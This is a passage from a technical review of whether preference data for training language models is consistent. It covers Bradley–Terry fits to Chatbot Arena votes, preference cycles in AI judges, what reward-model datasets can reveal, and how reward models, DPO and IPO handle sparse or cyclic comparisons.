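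Xing's simulations may also understate the noise, because they treat the votes on a pair as independent, with a fixed probability. Real votes can cluster, for example when one user votes several times or the mix of prompts changes. In a larger log of Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues measured 1.71 times as much variation as independent votes would produce. Xing's likelihood-ratio statistic is 1.64 times its expected value, so extra variation of that size could explain the excess. This comparison is rough, because the datasets differ and the figure of 1.71 may include some real misfit.

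Even a real misfit to the Bradley–Terry model would not show that anyone's preferences are cyclic, since the votes combine many people and prompts. Suppose that on half the prompts, A beats both B and C 90% of the time, and B and C each beat the other half the time. On the other half, A and B each beat the other half the time, and both beat C 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores fit each half exactly. In the combined votes, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, but Bradley–Terry scores that match the first two rates would predict 84% for the third.

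Xing proposes instead that voters pay closer attention to some comparisons than to others. Attention multiplies the log odds on each pair, and if the multiplier varies between pairs, the cycle sums are no longer zero. Xing says the votes are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

### Votes between closely related models

Bakshi and colleagues studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, including many near-copies, such as two versions of the same model. Their hypothesis comes from older work on choice. When two options are almost identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than its overall score suggests. To measure this, they multiplied the score difference by a factor k for each kind of relationship:

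$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = k_{ij}\,(r_i - r_j),$$

with k = 1 for unrelated models. They dropped ties and used pairs with at least 50 decisive votes.

| Relationship | Multiplier k | 95% interval | Slope of direct on indirect log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.28 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.23 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.10 |
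| Unrelated | 1 (fixed) | – | 0.99 |

The last column reports a check that does not use the multipliers. For two models with at least three shared opponents, the researchers compared the log odds from their direct votes with those implied by their results against the shared opponents. Each shared opponent closes a triangle, and under the Bradley–Terry model the slope between the two sets of log odds should be 1. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The difference in log odds is about eight times the standard error of the direct result. Votes on 53 newer models gave results in the same direction, though the interval for each multiplier reached or nearly reached 1.

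This is stronger evidence than Xing's of a real departure from Bradley–Terry scores, because the researchers defined the relationships before looking at any votes. But it is not evidence of preference cycles, because a positive multiplier never changes the sign of the log odds. Under this model, the ranking by score therefore agrees with every majority.

Including the multipliers barely changes the leaderboard order. The rank correlation with the plain Bradley–Terry scores is 0.9999, no model moves by more than 8 Elo points or three places, and no two related models swap positions. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, which limits the multipliers' effect on the scores. For related models, however, the plain scores predict log odds that are about 9% too close to zero. A lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should therefore collect direct votes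 between them.

If there were large, stable cycles among the models, a method that allows cyclic win rates should predict new votes better. Bakshi and colleagues tried several flexible statistical models that had to find unusual pairs from the votes alone. On held-out votes, they reduced the prediction loss by at most 0.2 units from a baseline of about 1,050, and they did worse than plain scores on pairs they had not seen.

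The multipliers are also evidence against a simple version of Xing's attention account. If voters find it hard to tell near-copies apart, limited attention should make votes between them less decisive, but these votes were more decisive. Related models did tie more often, in about 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated ones. Counting ties as half wins reduces the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so the size of the effect depends on how ties are counted here too.

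### Cycle rates of AI judges

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges produce cycles on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four candidate responses for most prompts. The judge compared all six pairs and could declare a tie. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle in 5.0% of the sets of four responses and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%, far below the 62.5% expected from coin flips.

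A judge can lower its cycle rate by declaring more ties, since ties add no arrows to the win graph. When strongly encouraged to find a winner, Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 6.7% of sets and was 85.7% accurate. When instructed to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, its cycle rate fell to 2.3% and its accuracy to 76.8%.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on answers from three models at a time to the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its choice probabilities, counting averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. By their definition, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models were compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9%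 to 22.9%.

Most of these cases are not preference cycles. Three comparisons with ties allowed have 27 possible patterns. The definition counts 14 of them as non-transitive, but only two of those are cycles. In one of the others, A ties B, B ties C, and A beats C. Bradley–Terry scores can produce this pattern. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, A should beat C 54% of the time, which is just outside the range for a tie. Without the tie range, the non-transitivity rates fall to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

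Xu and colleagues traced much of the non-transitivity to position bias, a tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position. Suppose three answers are equally good, but the judge picks whichever comes first 75% of the time. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, each answer beats the next 75% of the time. Collecting more labels with the same ordering would strengthen the evidence for this cycle, even though it comes entirely from the order in which the answers are shown.

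GPT-4-Turbo compared three closely matched models on 805 instructions. For 217 of these, its choices on all three pairs were the same in both presentation orders, and only one of the 217 was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Using both orders for every pair gave 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than choosing one order at random. However, a judge whose individual answers are more stable can be less consistent overall. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order, but its non-transitive cases rose from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie range.

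### Whether the judges' cycles are random errors

Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles they measured mainly to random error, and support this with a model in which the responses have a true ranking and each comparison independently contradicts it with the same probability. In their simulations, 85% of the judgments that their method removed to break cycles were errors. This result is useful if the model is right, but it cannot confirm the model, because random error is the only source of cycles in the simulation. They list the claim that cycles are mainly random as an assumption, and acknowledge that a judge weighing several qualities may have genuinely cyclic preferences.

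They also cite a training experiment in which reversing judgments in cycles gave a slightly lower average score than deleting them (51.0 versus 51.6), but the gap was smaller than the standard deviation across runs. Reversing randomly chosen judgments would probably do harm whatever caused the cycles.

Their model can produce the observed cycle rates only if random errors are rare. Ignoring ties, cycle rates of 5.0% and 8.2% in sets of four responses require error rates of about 1.7% and 2.9% per comparison. The simulations used error rates of 10% to 30%, which would put cycles in 25% to 54% of such sets. Qwen3-32B was wrong in about 14% of the comparisons used to measure its accuracy. If all its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, about a third of its sets would contain a cycle, but only 6.7% did. Most of its mistakes must therefore follow some pattern, such as a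 consistent preference for a worse response or confusion between responses of similar quality. Liu and colleagues allow for consistent biases, but if most mistakes follow a pattern, the cycles may too.

Xu and colleagues come closer to a repetition test. They found no preference cycle among the overall win rates of 20 models when they averaged four calls for each comparison. When they kept only one randomly chosen call, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. Averaging should remove cycles caused by noise in this way, but the four calls also balanced the order of the answers, so the experiment does not separate random error from position bias.

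The finding that cycles are more common among closely matched models is consistent with both noise and real cycles. A judge makes more random mistakes on close pairs, and a stable cyclic part of its preferences can reverse a majority only when the score gap is small.

Song and colleagues' experiment with gambles is evidence that some AI judges have real cycles. The researchers read the choice probabilities directly, so a few unlucky answers could not have produced the majority cycles they found. But choosing between gambles is a different task from judging responses.

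The most direct test would be to give the sets that contained cycles to the same judge again, in both orders and at a temperature above 0. Liu and colleagues report no such test. If every comparison had the same 2.9% error rate, about 8% of the sets would contain a cycle in any new round. Sets of four equal responses would contain a cycle 62.5% of the time, but its direction would vary between rounds. A strong real cycle would return in the same direction in most rounds.

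## What reward-model datasets allow one to check

The annotators who label a reward-model dataset compare only answers to the same prompt. The comparison graph therefore has at least one separate component for each prompt, and every loop lies among answers to a single prompt. Finding a preference cycle requires both a loop and labels that could have contradicted each other, and many preference datasets lack one or the other.

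### Loops per prompt

If annotators compare every pair among K answers to a prompt, the graph has K(K − 1)/2 edges, K points and one component. The number of independent loops is therefore

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2} - K + 1 = \frac{(K-1)(K-2)}{2},$$

which is 0 for two answers, 1 for three, 3 for four and 28 for nine.

Preference datasets commonly have two answers per prompt. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the interface from Anthropic's early chatbot research, where a labeler talks to the model and chooses between two answers. When labelers choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose. The conversation so far then acts as a new prompt with its own pair of answers, so ten turns give ten comparisons that form no loops.

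Showing people more answers does not necessarily create loops. Midjourney and most other popular image generators offer several images at once and record which one the user selects. Choosing one of four images gives three comparisons, each between the chosen image and one of the others. These comparisons form a star, which has no loops. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers, the highest-rated answer to each prompt is usually paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The reward model then trains on only one comparison per prompt, even when the dataset has ratings for more answers.

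Developers also tend to collect labels in batches, on answers from the latest version of the model they are training. According to Lambert, data collection for Meta's Llama 2 had 14 stages. If a later batch reuses a prompt with new answers, those answers form a separate component unless annotators also compare some of them with the old ones.

### Consistency imposed by the way people gave the labels

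InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but the eight between neighbours in the list determine the other 28, so the comparisons cannot form a cycle. The absence of cycles in such data is therefore no evidence that the labeler's preferences are transitive. She might have contradicted herself if she had judged the 36 pairs separately.

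Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They accept that cycles cannot form when each prompt has only two answers, but argue that they can in data like InstructGPT's, where labelers had more answers to compare. To their knowledge, labelers did not have to give a strict ranking. But in the passage they quote, InstructGPT's developers describe giving labelers four to nine responses "to rank", and even a ranking with ties cannot produce a cycle. The argument applies better to datasets in which labelers judge each pair separately. Xiao and colleagues also point out that each comparison usually has only one labeler, because a second would double the cost, so such data also cannot show whether labelers agree with each other.

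Numerical ratings impose consistency in the same way. Each answer has a rating before anyone forms pairs, so sorting the answers by rating gives a ranking that fits every pair. Using all the pairs in UltraFeedback, instead of one per prompt, would add loops but no cycles, as long as each answer has a single overall rating. Automatic checks work like ratings with two levels. In mathematics, for example, developers can pair correct answers with incorrect ones. Four correct and four incorrect answers give 16 pairs and nine independent loops, but no cycles, because every arrow runs from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

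An overall rating can hide a conflict between criteria. Suppose three answers receive these ratings:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, but all three have the same average rating. A reader can find this cycle if the dataset includes the separate ratings, but not if it includes only the averages.

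When several people each rank the same answers, the majority preferences can form a cycle, and Bradley–Terry scores may not fit. A mixture of rankings always fits, because the submitted rankings are themselves such a mixture. One can therefore use these data to test for ordinal and score consistency, but not for population consistency. Testing all three requires several judgments of each pair, with each pair judged separately.

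### What existing datasets can test

Outsiders often cannot tell how a developer collected its comparisons. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent datasets of human preferences released for models. The table covers datasets whose structure is at least partly public, including three sets of comparisons made for research on AI judges and reward models.

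| Dataset | Comparisons for each prompt | Source of labels | What one can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early chatbot data (2022) | One pair at each turn, no loops | A person's choice | Nothing about consistency |
| UltraFeedback, with the usual pairing | One pair, no loops | Ratings of single answers | Nothing about consistency |
| InstructGPT (2022) | All pairs among 4 to 9 answers, 3 to 28 independent loops | A labeler's ranked list | Nothing about cycles, because the list rules them out |
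| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | One pair, no loops | Three to five people, independently | Agreement between annotators |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) | Pairs of answers, some judged twice | Ten people | Whether people repeat their choices |
| Qiu and colleagues (2025) | Random pairs from a pool of answers | GPT-4, one pair at a time | Cycles, wherever the pairs form a loop |
| *Voting with the Graph* (2025) | All six pairs among four answers, 3 independent loops | An AI judge, one pair at a time | Cycles in the judge's preferences |

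The only two datasets here suitable for finding cycles have labels from AI judges. People's preferences may contain as many cycles or more, but the human data would not reveal them. HelpSteer3-Preference has several labels on each pair, so it gives a rough estimate of how often people prefer one answer to the other. To test for cycles, annotators would also have to compare a third answer with each of those two, which would triple the comparisons for each prompt.

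One label per pair can be enough if many prompts have three answers with all three pairs labelled. Suppose a different annotator judges each pair independently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, at most a quarter of these triples should form cycles, however close the answers are. A clearly higher rate would show that Bradley–Terry scores do not fit the annotators' combined preferences on at least some prompts, but a lower rate would not settle whether the scores fit.

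Some interfaces also record the strength of each preference. Anthropic's interface used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the answers to a binary choice before training. If annotators judged A against B, B against C, and A against C separately, one could use the strengths to check whether A's lead over C is roughly the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. This would work only if equal steps on the scale represented equal differences in preference.

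### How a network connects separate prompts

A vote on Chatbot Arena is also a single comparison between two answers to a user's own prompt. The loops in Xing's analysis exist only because Xing counted all of a language model's answers as the same option. A reward model similarly connects prompts through features that answers share.

We can write the reward as r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)), where φ maps a prompt and an answer to a list of numerical features and g maps those features to a reward. Answers with the same features must receive the same reward, even if they belong to different prompts, and answers with similar features usually receive similar rewards. Training on a label for one prompt therefore changes the rewards on other prompts, even though no comparison connects them.

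Scoring answers by shared features can create a contradiction in data that have no loops. Suppose the features record only whether an answer is a list, a paragraph or a table. An annotator prefers a list to a paragraph for a recipe, a paragraph to a table for a question about history, and a table to a list for train times. The three comparisons have no answers in common, so a separate score for each answer would fit them perfectly. But a network with only these features has to assign one reward to each format, and the three preferences then form a cycle. Adding a feature for the topic removes the cycle.

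When a dataset has only one pair of answers per prompt, a reward model may fit it poorly because the model's features are inadequate, so a poor fit does not show that the annotators' preferences are cyclic. If the model predicts new comparisons well, its features generalize across prompts, but this does not show that annotators would compare three answers to the same prompt consistently.

### Lost information and disagreement

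Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's error into a part due to its features and a part that no reward based on those features can avoid, plus any error from fitting the reward badly. They assume that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. Let p̄ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to another. For any pair, let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs of answers to the same prompt that have the same features as that pair. The excess loss is the difference between the reward's average loss and the loss of someone who predicts every comparison with p̄. It equals

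$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^* = \mathbb E\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb E\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where Δr is the difference in reward, and

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

is the average extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p. The "embedding loss", which comes first, measures the information lost by treating different answers as alike. The other term, the "agreement cost", measures how far the reward is from the averaged probabilities. It stays above zero for every possible reward if those probabilities are not score-consistent. The split is exact because a reward gives the same prediction for all pairs with the same features.

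Their example has three answers, each with two binary features. A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time. If the network uses only the first feature, it must give A and C the same reward, so it predicts that C beats A 50% of the time. With both features, it can give all three answers different rewards, but no rewards fit all three preferences because they form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

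Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can reveal cycles that don't show up with coarser ones. The table gives the losses, averaged over the three pairs, for the best possible reward in this example.

| Features used | Answers treated as alike | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| First only | A and C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
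| Both | None | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With only the first feature, the averaged probabilities are all 1/2, because B loses to A two-thirds of the time but beats C equally often, and these results cancel. Adding the other feature reveals the cycle without making the predictions worse.

More generally, if richer features include all the information in the coarser ones, the network can produce the same rewards as before without using the extra information, so the lowest possible total loss cannot rise. Richer features may still do harm when labels are scarce, because the network can fit noise, but the decomposition leaves this problem out by assuming exact probabilities.

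The theory behind the tradeoff consists of lower bounds. For d features, the excess loss is at least

$$2e_d+\tfrac12\,\lambda^2 c_d.$$

$e_d$ is the average squared difference between p̄ and p̃. $c_d$ is a weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, and $\lambda$ is the log odds of a majority of exactly 1/2 + δ. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃. Dong and colleagues prove that $e_d$ never rises as features are added, while a lower bound on the cycle probability never falls. Together, these results make the lower bound on the total loss highest for the richest features, whatever the value of δ. The bound therefore cannot be used to find the best number of features, and the loss itself may not rise when the bound does.

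They acknowledge that the cycle probability may not rise steadily as features become richer, and can even fall to zero. Suppose nine answers have scores of 10, 20, 30, ..., 90, so that the better answer almost always wins. Coarse features divide them into three groups: {20, 40, 90}, {10, 60, 80} and {30, 50, 70}. A random answer from the first group beats one from the second about five times in nine. The second group beats the third at the same rate, and so does the third against the first. The averaged probabilities therefore form a cycle, even though Bradley–Terry scores fit the individual answers exactly. The cycle disappears when the features distinguish all nine answers.

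### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot answers). For the real data, they used language models to turn text into features. They grouped items with the same features, fitted one score per group and varied the number of features. They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, the change in an answer's probability during training serves as its reward.

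On all the datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Dong and colleagues show these results as curves, but don't tabulate the values or estimate how much choosing the best number would help.

The lowest point is difficult to interpret, because adding nested features cannot make an exact fit worse. The researchers calculated the losses on the full datasets rather than on held-out comparisons, so overfitting to scarce labels does not explain why the loss rises after that point. The fitting may have stopped early, or the groups may not have been nested. In the DPO experiments, they averaged the trained chatbot's implicit rewards within each group without refitting the chatbot for each number of features, so the total loss could rise.

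The experiments also differ from ordinary reward modeling. A reward network does not give each group of answers a score that can be set independently, and it scores answers to prompts, not jokes or sushi. The Jester and Sushi comparisons come from individuals' ratings and rankings, so any cycles arise from combining different people's preferences. MT-Bench is closer to the data that developers use because people judged chatbot answers directly.

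Training the features and the reward together does not guarantee a good balance. Dong and colleagues model repeated rounds in which the chatbot produces high-reward answers more often and the reward model learns from the new mix. The embedding error and the frequency of cycles can each rise or fall between rounds. The process settles only if all the answers still in use have the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. In a synthetic experiment with ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

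### Answers that share their opening sentences

Qiu and colleagues compared ordinary preference data, which they call chain-based, with tree-based data. In chain-based data, a language model writes each answer independently. In tree-based data, the prompt is the root of a tree, each branch adds a segment of text, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete answer. Two answers on neighbouring leaves may have the same opening and differ only in their last few sentences. The tree describes how the model writes the answers, not which pairs judges compare.

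The trees have up to three levels and two branches at each point, so each has at most eight answers. The answers are paired at random for comparison, so the comparison graph can contain loops. In a full tree, each answer shares two segments with one other answer, one segment with two others, and shares only the prompt with the remaining four.

To explain why shared openings might help, the researchers model reward learning as inference on a graph of all possible answers. Some edges join answers that a judge compared, and others join answers whose rewards a pretrained network would tend to treat as related, for example because their meanings are similar. The network can estimate the difference between two answers by following a path between them, and uncertainty accumulates along the path as it does in a chain of comparisons. Because the graph model assumes that every answer has a true score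 and that contradictions come from noise in the judgments, it cannot help determine whether a consistent ranking exists.

The theory does not favour tree-based data in every case. Let n be the number of comparisons, and let α, between 0 and 1, describe how quickly the uncertainty within clusters of related answers falls as the clusters become smaller. For diverse answers, when related answers still leave substantial uncertainty about each other's rewards, the bound on the average uncertainty is lower for tree-based data by a factor of

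$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n}.$$

If that uncertainty is negligible, ordinary data are better by a factor of $(\log n)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. In the other cases considered, the two types of data are equivalent for large datasets. With 20,000 comparisons and α = 0.5, the factors are about 1.4 in favour of tree-based data and 2.5 in favour of ordinary data. Both factors leave out unknown constants, so they cannot be used to predict which type would do better in practice.

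Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 20,000 pairs of each type for each of three tasks. They trained reward models on these labels and used those models to train chatbots with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared how the chatbots answered new prompts.

| Task | Tree-based preferred to ordinary | Text to read per answer, ordinary | Text to read per answer, tree-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% | 427 | 316 |
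| School mathematics | 63% | 325 | 245 |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 152 | 151 |
| Average | 65% | 301 | 237 |

Another experiment generated between 4 and 512 answers per prompt and trained the chatbot on the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers kept improving the results with the tree-based reward model, but helped little with the ordinary one.

These gains may not come entirely from the shared openings. The researchers also used different sampling settings for the two types of data, with more randomness at the start of a tree and less towards the end. The conversation answers in the tree-based data were about 15% shorter, even counting the shared openings, and GPT-4 had instructions to watch for verbosity. GPT-4 was both the labeler and the final judge, so the win rates reflect its standards, and human readers might find a smaller difference.

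The lengths in the table exclude shared openings, which annotators do not have to judge. On average, annotators read about 21% less with the tree-based data for the same number of comparisons. The reduction comes from the conversation and mathematics tasks, and there is almost none for summaries.

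## What a fitted reward does with sparse or cyclic comparisons

A reward model gives every answer a single number, so the answers can always be ranked, even if the training labels formed cycles or were random.

Suppose annotators compare three answers equally often. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and C beats A 66% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores about 0.05, C about −0.01 and B about −0.04. These scores rank the answers A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities. On new comparisons, this ranking would agree with the annotators only 46% of the time, while the ranking A, B, C would agree 57% of the time. Someone who saw only the three scores could not tell that they came from a cycle.

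The best fit to a perfectly balanced cycle is a tie. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, A over B, B over C and C over A each have one label, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. But a network that also has to fit other prompts will rarely output exactly equal rewards, so a ranking usually appears here too.

### Offsets between separate groups

If the comparison graph has several components, the labels leave one constant undetermined for each component. Between prompts, this usually does no harm. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, give the standard formula for the chatbot that maximises reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

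$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward on one prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the chatbot doesn't change. The constant matters only if the developer compares rewards across prompts, for example to discard prompts with low rewards.

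Within a prompt, an undetermined offset can greatly change how often the chatbot produces each answer. Suppose annotators compare A with B, and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. A and C each win two times in three. If β is 1 and the starting model produces all four answers equally often, the trained chatbot produces A a third of the time when the two pairs have the same average score. It produces A 3% of the time if C and D both score 3 points higher, and 64% of the time if they both score 3 points lower. All three sets of scores fit the labels equally well.

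When each answer has its own score, gradient descent arbitrarily sets the offset between groups of answers that no comparison connects. Each label raises the winner's score by exactly as much as it lowers the loser's, so each group's average score stays at its initial value. Suppose labelers prefer A to B and C to D, but never compare answers across the two pairs. If all scores start at zero, both pairs keep the same average, so C gets a higher reward than B even if A and B came from a strong model and C and D from a weak one.

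In a neural network, shared features determine the offset. If annotators on other prompts preferred answers that resemble A and B, the network will probably score both of them above C and D. This may be a good guess, but the labels on this prompt cannot confirm it.

### When finite scores exist

The Bradley–Terry loss has finite best scores, unique up to adding the same constant to all of them, if and only if, for every split of the options into two groups, each group wins at least once against the other. Zermelo found this condition in the 1920s, and L. R. Ford gave it again in 1957. A connected comparison graph doesn't guarantee finite scores, because one group may still win every comparison against the other.

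To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group has beaten the other but never lost to it. Raising every score in the winning group by the same amount improves the fit on each comparison between the groups and doesn't change the fit on comparisons within them. Each further increase lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimize it. If nobody compared the two groups, the same increase doesn't change the loss, so the scores are not unique.

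The condition is also sufficient. If the scores spread out without limit, the gap between some pair of neighbours in the sorted list must also grow without limit. By assumption, an option below that gap has beaten one above it at least once, and the loss on that label grows with the gap. The loss is therefore lowest at finite scores. These scores are unique because the loss is strictly convex in the score differences.

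The condition means that the win graph, which has an arrow for every label, is strongly connected. Xing uses a simpler sufficient condition, that the comparison graph is connected and every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so both options in every compared pair win sometimes.

With one label per pair, the condition means that finite best-fitting scores exist only if the labels contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the labels fit a ranking perfectly, but no finite scores are best because A never loses and C never wins. If C beats A instead, the labels form a cycle and finite best-fitting scores exist. In general, score differences within a strongly connected component approach finite values, while the gaps between components grow without limit. In the earlier example where A and E lay outside the cycle of B, C and D, A's score would rise and E's would fall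 indefinitely, while B, C and D would approach a tie.

### What keeps the scores finite in practice

Most preference datasets have one label on one pair of answers per prompt. If every answer had its own score, fitting would push the two scores in each pair apart without limit, so something other than the labels has to keep the gap finite.

One option is to add artificial votes, as Xing did by giving each side of every pair half a win. Another is to add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. The table shows the result of each for one pair with one label.

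| Method | Score gap | Predicted chance that the preferred answer wins again |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win added to each side | 1.10 | 75% |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 2.13 | 89% |
| Penalty with λ = 0.01 | 3.91 | 98% |
| Penalty with λ = 0.001 | 5.83 | 99.7% |

The annotator made the same choice in each row. The difference between 75% and 99.7% comes entirely from the developer's settings.

Stopping training early also works, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty, so the gap grows more and more slowly. With a small, fixed step size, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5. The final gap then depends on how long training ran.

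Early stopping and a squared penalty on the scores can also change the order of the answers. Suppose A beats B, and B beats C, D and E, with one label per pair and no other comparisons. The graph is a tree, and every ranking that fits it puts A first and B second. But after one step of gradient descent from equal scores, B is ahead of A, because B has three wins and one loss while A has only one win. With the squared penalty and λ = 0.5, A scores 0.87 and B scores 0.61, which is the right order. The order reverses when λ is above about 1.2. With λ = 2, for example, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.31.

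Shared features can keep the scores finite without any penalty. Suppose a reward model's only feature is whether an answer is a list, and 100 annotators each compare a list with a paragraph on a different prompt. If 70 prefer the list, the best fit puts the reward for a list log(70/30), or about 0.85, above the reward for a paragraph. The 30 opposing labels keep this gap finite. A network with enough features to tell all 100 prompts apart could fit every label, and the gaps would again grow without limit. This may be one reason InstructGPT's reward model overfitted so quickly when its developers shuffled the pairs.

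### Direct preference optimization

DPO skips the reward model but inherits these problems. Solving the formula for the best chatbot for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the chatbot π directly. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels and DPO doesn't require the offset between prompts.

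Under DPO, a pair with one label still has no finite best reward gap. An answer's probability cannot exceed 1, so the preferred answer's reward cannot exceed $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The gap can keep growing only if the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. This is true for every positive β, so a stronger penalty slows the approach to zero but doesn't prevent it. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO enforces the penalty only at the optimum, not during training, which makes overfitting easier.

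The loss also doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely. Both answers can lose probability if the rejected one loses it faster, and the chatbot then produces more answers that nobody compared. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this effect, called likelihood displacement, to the limits of a fixed dataset. It is also an offset problem, because the labels determine the gap between the two answers but not their level relative to all the others.

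Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the gap finite by changing the loss. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, the loss is the squared difference between the reward gap and 1, so for a pair with one label it is lowest at a gap of 1. If a proportion p of the labels favour A, the loss is lowest when the gap between A and B is 2p − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The effect on the chatbot can still be large. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of producing the preferred answer instead of the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

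Raheja and Pochhi also report a theorem that DPO and IPO are guaranteed to find the best chatbot only if the data cover the answers of every candidate chatbot. Reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best chatbot's answers, because it generates new answers during training. But the reward model still has to score those new answers, and when nobody has compared them, it relies on features they share with answers that people have compared.

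Cycles affect DPO the same way they affect reward models, and Dong and colleagues extend their decomposition of the loss to DPO. If the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, the best DPO fit gives all three answers equal rewards, so the chatbot produces them in the same proportions as before training.

### How a fit can contradict a majority

When the log odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit approximates the set of score differences closest to them. Xing uses three options to show that this can put two of them in the wrong order even when some ranking agrees with every majority preference. In the example, A beats both B and C with log odds ε, and B beats C with log odds 5ε, where ε is small and positive. The judges compare all three pairs equally often.

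At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. For small log odds, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so the same must hold for each option's total log odds. With C's score set to 0, this gives one equation for A and one for B:

$$2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon.$$

The solution is $r_A=\tfrac83\varepsilon$ and $r_B=\tfrac{10}3\varepsilon$. B ranks above A, although A wins both of its comparisons. The table gives the two parts of the log odds in units of ε.

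| Comparison | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

The reversal can also occur at larger values of ε. With ε = 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The exact fit scores A at 0.98 and B at 1.11, and predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time.

If the judges had skipped one of the pairs, the remaining two would form a tree, and the scores would fit them exactly.

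| Pair left out | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 5 | 0 | B, A, C |
| A and C | 6 | 5 | 0 | A, B, C |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| None | 8/3 | 10/3 | 0 | B, A, C |

The number of labels on each pair matters too. If judges compare A with B w times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A's lead over B is

$$\varepsilon\left(1-\frac{5}{2w+1}\right),$$

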